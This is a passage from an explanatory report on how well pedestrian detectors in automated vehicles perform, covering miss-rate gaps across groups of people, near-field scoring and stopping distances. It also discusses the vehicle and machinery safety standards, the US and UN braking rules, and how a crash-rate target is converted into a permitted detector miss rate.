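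Both tests measured braking, and a car can detect a person without braking. In all five daylight runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned its driver from more than 23 metres away, so it had detected something. But it never applied its emergency brake in those runs, and in two of them it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

### Children, women and skin tone

Li's team also compared miss rates between groups of people. Two people labelled the pedestrians in the photographs as adults or children and as men or women, while skin-tone labels already existed for one of the four image collections. The revision left two of the results almost unchanged and removed the third:

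| Gap in average miss rate | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.7 points | 20.1 points (children missed more) |
| Women and men | 1.1 points | 1.2 points (women missed more) |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.5 points (darker missed more) | 0.4 points (lighter missed more) |

The evidence is strongest for the gap between children and adults. In Li's results, the eight detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults. All eight missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. At night, they missed 63% of the children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite separate work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, compared with about 1.8 times in Li's results.

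Li's team thinks detectors miss children more often than adults mainly because children are smaller. A 1.1-metre child 10 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult about 15 metres away. If so, the gap might shrink in a comparison of children and adults who appear the same size. The problem would be no less serious, because a car would still detect a child later than an adult in the same place. The photographs contained only 591 children, against 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance had produced the gap, the team discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap remained. This check does not show whether a shortage of children in the training images contributed.

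During the day, the detectors missed about 17% of both women and men. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeat the overall figure for women but did not test it themselves, so this result still needs independent confirmation.

The skin-tone result received the most publicity, including a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. The 7.5-point gap first reported is now out of date because the paper's revised results replaced it. In the revision, none of the four specialised detectors had a significant gap. Three of the general-purpose ones did, but they missed people with lighter skin more often, by 2 to 4 points. Both versions used the same number of labels (2,724 people with lighter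 skin and 789 with darker skin), so extra data cannot account for the change. The revision does not settle the question for every detector. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite another study that found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light.

### What averages hide

Children made up only 3% of the people with age labels in Li's photographs, so they barely affect a detector's overall score. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, for an overall miss rate of 5.9%. If it had missed every child, that rate would have been 8.0%, and it would still have ranked second of the eight detectors.

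Benchmarks often use mean average precision (mAP), a single number that combines precision at many levels of recall, usually for several types of object. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a detector can have a high mAP and still make systematic errors, and they prefer plain counts of misses and false positives. Fraunhofer likewise says that a single average over a whole test set shows little or nothing about a detector's weak points. Averages in crash statistics can also hide weaknesses. IIHS found that automatic brakes with pedestrian detection reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

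Splitting the results by group shows who the detector misses, but it still gives a person on a distant pavement as much weight as one right in front of the vehicle.

### Counting only the people near the car

The usual CityPersons score covers a "reasonable" subset of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Most of them are far away. It can also leave out someone standing directly in front of the car if the labels record too little of their body as visible. Feifel and colleagues therefore sorted the labelled people into five categories, using a version of the images in which every pixel has a label:

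- **Foreground:** clearly visible and near the car (348 people).
- **Background:** clearly visible but further away (1,269).
- **Environmental occlusion:** largely hidden by objects such as cars, signs or plants, or by the edge of the image (364).
- **Crowd occlusion:** largely hidden by other people (438).
- **Ambiguous occlusion:** hidden by both (130).

They divided false positives into three types. A scale error is a box centred on a real person but of the wrong size. A localisation error is a box that overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.25, but not enough to count as a match. Every other false positive is a ghost, which doesn't correspond to any real person. They consider ghosts the most disruptive.

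The standard score looks at nine confidence thresholds, which testers choose so that false positives range from one per hundred images to one per image. It then takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

Score = (MR₁ × MR₂ × … × MR₉)^(1/9)

The team changed two things. It calculated each miss rate (MR) for one category of people at a time, and it chose the thresholds by counting only ghosts instead of all false positives. It then trained each of four network designs 11 times from different random starting points, making 44 networks, and compared the average scores (lower is better):

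| Design | Standard score | Near people only | Near people and ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% (1st) | 3.8% (1st) | 1.6% (1st) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% (2nd) | 4.7% (3rd) | 2.8% (4th) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% (3rd) | 5.2% (4th) | 2.2% (3rd) |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% (4th) | 4.5% (2nd) | 1.9% (2nd) |

The best design stayed first, but FPN-ResNet-50 rose from last to second, swapping places with MDLA-UP-34. On the final measure, the top two designs' uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could be better. An engineer who chose by the standard score would have had good reason to reject FPN-ResNet-50, even though it may be as good as the winner where performance matters most.

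The new score averages over nine thresholds, but a car has to run at one, so the team also looked for the highest threshold at which each network missed the fewest near people. Of the 44 networks, 37 could find all 348 people. The other seven missed one person even at a threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost anything. Four of those seven were FPN-ResNet-50 networks, while all 11 of the bottom-ranked MDLA-UP-34 networks found everybody. At these thresholds the networks also produced many ghosts, and the lowest rate was 0.48 per image.

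The paper appeared in November 2025, but its copyright line is from 2022 and it compares no detector newer than that, so its scores are out of date as a guide to current networks. Another weakness is that "foreground" excludes anyone who is largely hidden, however close, so a person emerging from behind a van 10 metres ahead does not count as near. The team also judges nearness by the height of the box, with a cut-off of 190 pixels, the height of a 1.7-metre adult at 22 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches that height only at about 14 metres, so the "near people" score excludes some of the children a car most needs to detect.

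### Stopping distance

The 22 metres come from an estimate of how far a car travels before it stops. The basic calculation adds the distance that the car covers before the brakes act to the distance that it covers while braking:

Stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. If a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking, or 19 metres in all.

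Suppose the detector misses a person standing in the road 80 metres ahead. The car can travel another 61 metres before it must react, which takes 4.4 seconds. At ten frames a second, the detector has over 40 more chances to find the person in that time.

Now suppose the person steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. Even if the detector finds them at once, the car cannot stop in time and hits them at about 29 km/h. If the detector misses them in only the first frame, the impact speed rises to about 33 km/h, and if it never finds them, the car hits them at 50 km/h. A miss is hazardous when it occurs where and when it can lead to injury, which includes even a one-frame miss at 15 metres but only a lasting miss at 80 metres.

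The boundary depends on speed and road surface. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 100 km/h the same car would need about 62 metres to stop. Feifel's team assumed a speed of only 30 km/h but a slippery road, where a car can brake at about 3 metres per second squared, and added 6 metres of allowances. On that surface, the car in the example would need about 40 metres instead of 19 at its original speed.

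Real brakes also take time to reach full force. In AAA's night tests, the Camry began to brake an average of 13 metres from the dummy and stopped between 1.4 and 2.1 metres short of it. It therefore took about 11 metres to stop from 40 km/h, while the formula's braking term gives less than 8.

### When relevance depends on a prediction

Most pedestrians near a moving car are not in its path. To decide whether missing one of them matters, a tester has to judge whether that person could enter the path before the car passes, which seems to require predicting what they will do next. Such predictions can be wrong, as Uber's were in Tempe, or an unforeseen event can put the person in the car's path, as when another car threw the San Francisco pedestrian into the taxi's lane. A safety score that ignored people whose predicted paths were harmless could have ignored both women.

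One option is to count every miss inside a conservative zone, rather than predict what each person will do. Feifel and colleagues do this with a 22-metre limit, which depends only on the car and the road but does not account for how far to the side a person is.

A more precise zone can use an upper limit on how fast people move, such as the 1.6 metres a second that Kurzidem and colleagues assume for factory workers. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.7 metres in that time, so 15 metres ahead of the car, the zone would extend that far to either side of its path. The pedestrian in San Francisco was one lane away from the taxi's path 2.9 seconds before it hit her. At 1.6 metres a second she could have covered 4.6 metres in that time, so this zone would probably have included her without anyone having to foresee the first collision.

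But people on streets also run. To include someone running at 5 metres a second, the zone 15 metres ahead would have to extend 5.4 metres to each side, which on many streets covers the whole pavement. A zone this wide is acceptable for scoring a detector, since at worst some harmless misses count against it. But a car that braked for everyone in the zone would hardly be able to drive through a town, so its software still has to predict who will step into the road.

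## How much detection error do safety standards and laws allow?

The main safety standards for vehicles and industrial machines do not state how many people a trained detector may miss. They limit how often hardware may fail, but the developer must propose and justify a limit on the detector's errors. Some laws set tests that the whole machine must pass. The strictest, a US rule on automatic emergency braking, allows no failures in its tests, but those tests cover only a few kinds of pedestrian in dry weather.

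### Levels and failure rates

Functional safety means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in electrical, electronic or software systems. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. They use it to set a level that determines how reliable the protective function has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard from which many industries have developed their own, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). ISO 13849, for the control systems of machinery, has five performance levels (PL a to PL e). ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL A to ASIL D).

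Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a fault on three scales: the severity of the possible injury (0 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (0 to 4), and how hard it would be for anyone to avert the harm (0 to 3). If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

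Suppose a fault could prevent a car from braking for pedestrians in a town. The injury could be fatal (3) and the situation is common (4). If the car has no driver, nobody can easily avoid the collision (3), so the total is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. If an attentive driver would almost always brake in time (1), the total is 8 and ASIL B is enough.

ISO 13849 uses a similar method. A robot arm needs the highest level, PL e, if it could cause serious injury, workers are often within its reach, and they would have little chance of getting out of the way.

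Most levels come with a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The figures for IEC 61508 apply to functions that operate continuously or often:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | | PL a | |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b and c | |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d | |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e | ASIL B and C (below 10⁻⁷) |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | | ASIL D (below 10⁻⁸) |

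ASIL A has no failure-rate limit, and the limit for ASIL B is only a recommendation. The ASIL D limit allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years of continuous driving.

These hourly figures are for random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from the failure rates of the parts. Programming mistakes are systematic faults, which the standards control through the development process. Higher levels require more thorough reviews and tests. For ASIL D, for example, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests showing that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome by itself.

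This approach works badly for a neural network, because very little of its behaviour depends on decisions that a programmer wrote. A few test images can exercise nearly every line of its code without revealing whether it detects people who crouch.

The hourly limits on hardware failures don't show how many people a detector may miss, because it can miss a crouching person while every part is working correctly. The units also differ, since recall is the share of people detected and the hardware limits count failures per hour. Converting between them requires knowing how often the machine encounters people.

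### Why fixing every fault is not enough

BMW ran into these problems with its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assessed the system's safety. According to the paper, the biggest obstacle to using ISO 26262 was its principle that developers should resolve every error they find. One example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current sensor system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Developers can improve the system, but they can't be certain that it will work under the next new combination of conditions.

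Werling and colleagues also point out that ISO 26262 starts from the specification of a safe system and deals only with departures from it. If the specification omits potholes, the analysis will not lead to any protection against them. The same applies to people lying in the road, whom SMIRK's requirements leave out.

### Errors without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) fills part of this gap for cars. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes harm from functional insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual division, in which ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 supplements it for systems with complex sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar.

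A functional insufficiency does no harm until some condition activates it. ISO 21448 calls this a triggering condition. For the Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS night tests, the reflective strips were a triggering condition. The hazardous behaviour was the failure to brake, which would have caused harm if the dummy had been a person and the driver had not reacted.

Developers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. If a known scenario is hazardous, the developer can retrain the detector, add a sensor or narrow the operational design domain, for instance by switching the system off at night. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can list them. For example, if reflective strips on clothing make a detector miss pedestrians, that hazard stays unknown until someone tests a dummy wearing them. Developers look for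 such scenarios in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads, and then have to argue that the ones they have not found are rare enough.

The developer decides what is rare enough by setting an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. For example, the criterion could be that the vehicle injures fewer people than human drivers do, that it is at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer then chooses a target for testing, such as a number of hours without a certain event. ISO 21448 requires the developer to justify the criterion but does not supply the number, so two companies could justify different limits for the same kind of car.

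A modest target for the failure rate can be enough when a human driver is the backup. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver could not control a violent steering movement, so a simple limiter, developed to ASIL D, prevents it. Most drivers can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so a developer might accept one such failure every 1,000 hours and check that rate on the road.

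Once the driver is allowed to look away, this division no longer works, and the sensors and software have to meet much stricter limits. ISO 21448 suggests that developers then break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance limits for its parts. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this. They also object to treating faults and insufficiencies under separate standards, which duplicates some work and can leave other work unassigned. They point out that most other industries treat an inadequate sensor as a functional safety problem like any other.

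### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

In December 2024 ISO published a supplement for AI in cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. (PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.)

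Much of the new material is about data. Developers have to write requirements for the training images, such as a certain share showing children or people at night. They also have to check that the dataset meets these requirements and keep the dataset up to date. Other chapters cover the period after release, when developers have to collect data from vehicles in use, re-examine their safety argument periodically and approve the detector again after retraining it.

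The supplement also gives a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers start from what the system must do for the vehicle, the range of inputs it will receive and the results of safety analyses, then add requirements to address weaknesses found during operation. For example, the developers of a detector for a city bus might start with a requirement to detect anyone within the stopping distance and later add one for detecting people under umbrellas.

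None of this sets a universal limit on missed detections. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to keep the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project therefore has to make its own case that its AI is safe, using both measured targets and qualitative reasoning.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents ISO/PAS 8800 as filling the gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave for AI. It fills that gap for data and the development process, but Werling and colleagues argue that it does not solve the main problem. Before applying ISO/PAS 8800, developers are supposed to use the two older standards to derive error rates for the AI component from the vehicle's risk limit. Those standards don't explain how to do this for a car whose driver may look away, so developers still don't know what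 error rate the detector has to meet.

ISO/PAS 8800 is likely to change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

### Conventional safety functions around AI

An engineer can avoid some of these problems by not relying on the network for safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) addresses this approach for all industries. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions.

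The report also sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing standards fit them. Existing standards are enough for the first class. The second class needs additional methods, which are available, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A deep neural network that detects people does not belong in the first class, because there is no complete specification of a person to check it against.

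The report describes ways to protect people from equipment that an AI system controls. A supervision function can keep the equipment within fixed limits, and other mechanisms can switch to another controller when necessary. For example, a network might plan a warehouse robot's route while a conventional controller caps the robot's speed and stops it if a laser scanner detects anything within its stopping distance. The network could then make mistakes without the robot hitting anyone, as long as the scanner and brakes work.

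This kind of design is the easiest to justify, because the established standards apply to the scanner and the brakes. But the scanner stops the robot for carts as well as workers, so it would not suit the robot arm in the factory project. If the machine has to treat people differently from objects, the safety function itself has to recognise people, and a simple supervisor can't check whether it has recognised them correctly.

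A more demanding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared jointly by a committee on AI and one on functional safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to the project listing from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*). BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute has staff helping to write TS 22440, consider it the most promising document for industrial machines but say developers cannot apply it yet.

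### Sensors that protect workers

Factories have long detected people with simpler equipment, such as light curtains, laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats. IEC 62046 covers how to choose, position and configure this equipment. ISO 13855 gives a formula for how far from the danger it must detect someone. The distance is the person's approach speed multiplied by the machine's stopping time, plus an allowance for, say, an arm reaching past the sensor. The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres a second, which Kurzidem's team also used. If a machine takes half a second to stop, the distance is 0.8 metres plus the allowance.

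The formula has no term for a sensor that fails to recognise a person. This is reasonable for a light curtain, which responds to anything that blocks its beams. But a neural network may fail to recognise a worker, and the arm could then hit them even if the distance was calculated correctly.

IEC TS 62998 covers safety sensors that have no dedicated product standard, including several sensors working together. It emphasizes systematic capability, which includes how well a sensor performs in conditions such as dust and bright light. It also relates the sensor's performance to the level that the safety function needs.

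Kurzidem and colleagues followed this route. They assessed the risks under ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery safety, and ISO 13849. Their main requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker should be improbable. They divided this into requirements for the parts of the system and assigned some of these requirements to the detector, along with a performance level determined under IEC TS 62998.

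However, they could not turn that level into a limit on misses, and they say that definite performance requirements for a machine-learning model are impossible to derive. Machinery standards require AI to be as safe as conventional software, but offer little guidance on choosing methods or measuring the result. The team therefore borrowed the process in ISO/PAS 8800 and repeatedly trained, tested and improved the detector. They can improve the detector this way, but the process doesn't define when it is good enough.

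### UL 4600 and the safety case

The main requirement of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers must consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes and explain any they leave out. An independent assessor then checks the safety case.

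UL 4600 also requires the developer to choose measurements that will show whether its safety case still holds once the product is in use. For example, if the safety case assumes that the detector misses at most one nearby pedestrian in 1,000, the developer has to keep checking that rate on the road. But the developer sets this limit itself, because UL 4600 doesn't specify a maximum.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) tabulates which weaknesses of neural networks various standards and laws cover. ISO 26262 has no ticks in the table, whereas UL 4600 has several, including one for generalisation, the ability to cope with inputs that differ from the training data. A tick means only that a document covers the topic, so a standard can have one without limiting how often a detector may fail.

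### The American braking test

Laws on emergency braking specify the dummy, speed and lighting for a test of whether the car hits the dummy. The test covers the whole system from sensor to brakes, so a manufacturer can use any detector that lets the car pass.

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, has the details. The car must not touch the dummy in any of these tests:

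| Dummy | Car's speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child walking out from behind two parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10 to 55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction as the car | 10 to 65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

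In the dark tests, ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, and testers use both dipped and full-beam headlights. These tests are hard for current cars. Only one of the four models in AAA's night trials avoided the dummy every time at 40 km/h, and the federal tests go up to 60 km/h.

But the tests omit many of the conditions in which detectors perform worst. The road is always dry, the air is clear and nobody crouches or lies down. The child appears only in daylight, although detectors miss children more often at night. Outside the test conditions, the car must still have an emergency brake that operates for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, but there is no required success rate.

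The rule has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies. That is enough to slow the car by about 9 km/h every second, so a car can brake gently without cause and still pass. Neither test contains anything that looks like a person, so a car that brakes hard for posters of people could pass both.

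The rule also bars manufacturers from providing an off switch except in police vehicles, although the system may turn off in certain situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode. Most drivers therefore have few ways to avoid false alarms, which makes the limited testing for them more of a problem.

### The compliance date

Most manufacturers have to comply by 1 September 2029, and smaller ones a year later. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a plan to move these dates to 2031 and 2032. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) condemned the delay as unnecessary, given that about 90% of new cars already have some kind of automatic emergency braking.

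The extension is only a proposal, though both headlines make it sound final, and the public has 60 days to comment on it. The deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA issues a final rule. A lawsuit could also change the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

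### The UN and European rules

UN Regulation No. 152, which many countries outside the United States use, is less strict. The car must avoid the pedestrian dummy at lower speeds, but at higher speeds, up to 60 km/h, it may hit the dummy if it has slowed down enough. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if the car fails one run. The car may fail up to 10% of all its pedestrian runs, which is one of the few permitted failure rates written into law. This rate applies to braking for a standard dummy on a test track, so it does not mean that a detector may miss 10% of real pedestrians.

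The UN rules for automated driving rely more on manufacturers' arguments that their vehicles are safe. UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, includes a fixed test in which a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view. But the new UN regulations for fully autonomous driving cover vehicles that might meet almost any situation, so manufacturers must present a safety case and show that they manage safety throughout a vehicle's life. Authorities audit this work, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and monitor it in use.

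The United States is considering its own tests for automated vehicles. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rule that would begin by asking the public how to assess the vehicles' safety. NHTSA expects to eventually identify driving skills that it can test objectively and repeatably.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess certain products before sale, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers can't certify these products themselves by following published standards, as they can for many other machines.

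It is unclear whether this requirement covers an ordinary person detector. Most detectors stop learning before they leave the factory and change only when someone installs an update. Most would therefore be exempt if "self-evolving" means only systems that continue to learn in use, but nearly all would be covered if it includes any behaviour that came from training. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate either way, so the independent assessor would still have to judge whether the developer's evidence was good enough.

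### Should there be a fixed limit?

Carmakers asked NHTSA to relax the fixed limit in FMVSS 127, and the agency responded in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). One request was to let a car pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five runs out of seven. The carmakers cited variation in tyres, brakes, track surfaces and light, as well as NHTSA's own research, in which no car avoided the dummy in every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

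The difference between the two rules is large. A car that avoids the dummy 90% of the time has a 97% chance of avoiding it in at least five of seven runs, but only a 48% chance of avoiding it in all seven. NHTSA has set no maximum number of runs, and a car fails if it collides even once.

NHTSA replied that its older brake tests allow several attempts because human test drivers vary in how they press the pedal, whereas in these tests the car brakes itself or a robot presses the pedal. It added that a second run on the same track would not fix a problem with the track. These points address many of the carmakers' examples, but sensor noise can still make a detector's output vary between runs. NHTSA says manufacturers should build in a safety margin for such variation.

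The carmakers also wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death a year. The agency considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. A no-contact requirement is defensible for a track test, because NHTSA may set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, but it would be impossible to meet for every pedestrian on every road.

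The carmakers argued that a strict limit on missed detections would make cars brake more often when nothing is there, and that NHTSA should address this false braking in the rule instead of ordering recalls afterwards. NHTSA preferred recalls because false braking varies so much that each kind needs its own investigation. It had no data on how often false braking happened, so it assumed that the new rule would not change the rate. It called the carmakers' fears speculative and noted that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, which leaves a wide margin for error.

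The main argument for a numerical limit is that it applies equally to everyone and outsiders can check it, whereas a developer that writes its own safety case has a financial interest in the conclusion. Werling and colleagues add that engineers need numerical limits to decide how good each sensor has to be and whether the whole vehicle is safe enough.

ISO, however, left numbers out of ISO/PAS 8800 on the grounds that no single set of requirements could suit so many uses. Kurzidem and colleagues argue that test results for a complex network are limited and open to interpretation, so developers need qualitative arguments as well. Kidd and Spivey also worry that manufacturers will design specifically to pass the test.

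A test is most useful for situations that a track can reproduce, such as an adult crossing a dark road. In those situations, there is little reason to accept a manufacturer's argument instead of a demonstration. Only a broader argument can cover situations that nobody tested, such as a child in the rain. That argument is much easier to challenge if the developer has to state the error rates it permits and how it chose them.

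Even a pass-or-fail limit depends on a judgement about what manufacturers can achieve, and NHTSA's judgement has changed. In 2024 the agency pointed to a car that had met nearly all the requirements and cost less than the market average, and concluded that the rest of the industry could catch up by 2029. In November 2026 its head said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and the agency asked the public for the data on false braking it had lacked when it wrote the rule.

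## How is a safety target turned into a permitted miss rate?

To set a limit on missed detections, a developer can start with an acceptable number of crashes and work backwards. Most misses are harmless, so the detector may miss more often than the car may crash. The permitted miss rate depends on how often the car is in a situation where a miss would cause a crash, and on how long a miss has to last to cause one.

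### From crashes to misses

The simplest model comes from Oboril and colleagues, whose motorway study deals mainly with misses. It is a single multiplication:

Crash rate = miss rate × probability of a dangerous situation

A dangerous situation is one in which a miss would lead to a collision. Dividing both sides by its probability gives the limit for the detector:

Permitted miss rate = acceptable crash rate / probability of a dangerous situation

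In the worked example, a self-driving car on a German motorway fails to detect the car it is following. The example counts only severe misses, where the missed car is closer than the safe following distance and the collision could seriously injure or kill someone.

The team took its probabilities from HighD, a collection of motorway traffic recordings made by drones. It treated a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach a slower car ahead within five seconds. The last column of this table is not in the paper and multiplies the two columns before it:

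| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100 to 130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130 to 180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1 | | 0.199 |

A car on the motorway is therefore in a dangerous situation about 20% of the time. The paper's results match a total of 0.199, although it once gives the total as 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range alone.

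For the acceptable crash rate, the team looked at human drivers. In 2019 there were 19,980 crashes with serious or fatal injuries on German motorways, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one severe crash in about 130,000 hours, which the team rounds to 100,000. A car that matches this record may have 10⁻⁵ severe crashes an hour, so the permitted rate of severe misses is

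10⁻⁵ / 0.199 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in about 20,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues think self-driving cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would tighten the limit to one severe miss in 200,000 or 2 million hours.

These limits are generous in one respect, because they allot all of the permitted crashes to missed detections. The team assumes that separate safety rules prevent planning errors and that duplicate hardware guards against brake and steering failures. Reserving half of the permitted crashes for these other failures would halve the permitted miss rate.

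The multiplication also works only if misses are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. Suppose they were twice as common, perhaps because heavy traffic both hides vehicles and brings them closer together. The permitted average would then fall from 5 to about 3 severe misses per 100,000 hours, by a calculation that is not in the paper.

The 0.199 is uncertain. The distribution of speeds in HighD kept changing as the team added recordings, so the collection is too small to represent German motorways. The recordings are also of human drivers. A self-driving car that kept a longer gap would spend less time in dangerous situations and could be allowed more misses, so the permitted miss rate depends partly on how the car drives.

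### Twelve missed frames an hour

Oboril and colleagues also calculated a crash rate from a detector's measured misses. They tested PointPillars, a detector for lidar data, on 1.4 hours of driving recorded by the company Lyft. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, or about 12 missed frames an hour (the paper misprints this as 12.1 errors a second). At that rate, the model predicts roughly one severe crash every 25 minutes.

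Twelve an hour is about 240,000 times the permitted rate, but it is a poor guide to the rate for a real vehicle. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and the test used only one type of sensor. A self-driving car would normally combine several cameras, lidars and radars, so that one could detect what another had missed. The recordings also lacked reliable speeds for other vehicles, so the team assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was stationary and the car was travelling at the speed limit. No public collection of motorway sensor data was large enough, so the model combined misses from Lyft's road data with traffic data from German motorways.

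Three events in 1.4 hours are also too few to give a reliable rate. By a standard calculation that the team did not include, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 an hour.

The result also depends on what counts as one miss. Counting the three events instead of the 17 frames gives about two misses an hour instead of 12. The team counted frames, treating each as an entirely new situation, and acknowledges that this is a weakness. In its example, a detector that loses a vehicle once for 500 frames out of 1,000 has the same error rate as one that loses it 100 times for five frames each. At ten frames a second, the first detector misses the vehicle for 50 seconds at a stretch and the second for half a second at a time.

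### What changes when the missed object is a person

The same division works for pedestrians, but every number has to change. Motorway recordings contain almost no pedestrians, so the developer needs data on how often people step in front of cars in the places where the system will drive. That rate will differ greatly between a street outside a school and a bypass.

The definition of a severe crash also has to change for pedestrians. Oboril and colleagues use a speed difference of 30 km/h, a rough guide to when people inside cars suffer serious injuries. Pedestrians have no car to protect them, and NHTSA expected some serious injuries even from contact at up to 10 km/h.

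Encounters with pedestrians are often brief, so they are easier to count than hours spent in danger. In an invented example, a car in a town has to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, and its developer accepts one severe crash with a pedestrian in a million hours. The car may then fail in one of every two million encounters. The detector may miss people in a larger share of images than that, because the car usually has many images of the same person and fails only if the detector misses that person for too long.

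The assumption that misses and danger are unrelated is harder to defend for pedestrians than for cars on a motorway. When someone walks out from behind a parked van, the van hides part of their body, so a detector is more likely to miss them, and they are so close to the car that a miss is dangerous. If a detector missed 5% of all pedestrians but half of those who stepped out like this, it would cause ten times as many of these crashes as the 5% rate would predict.

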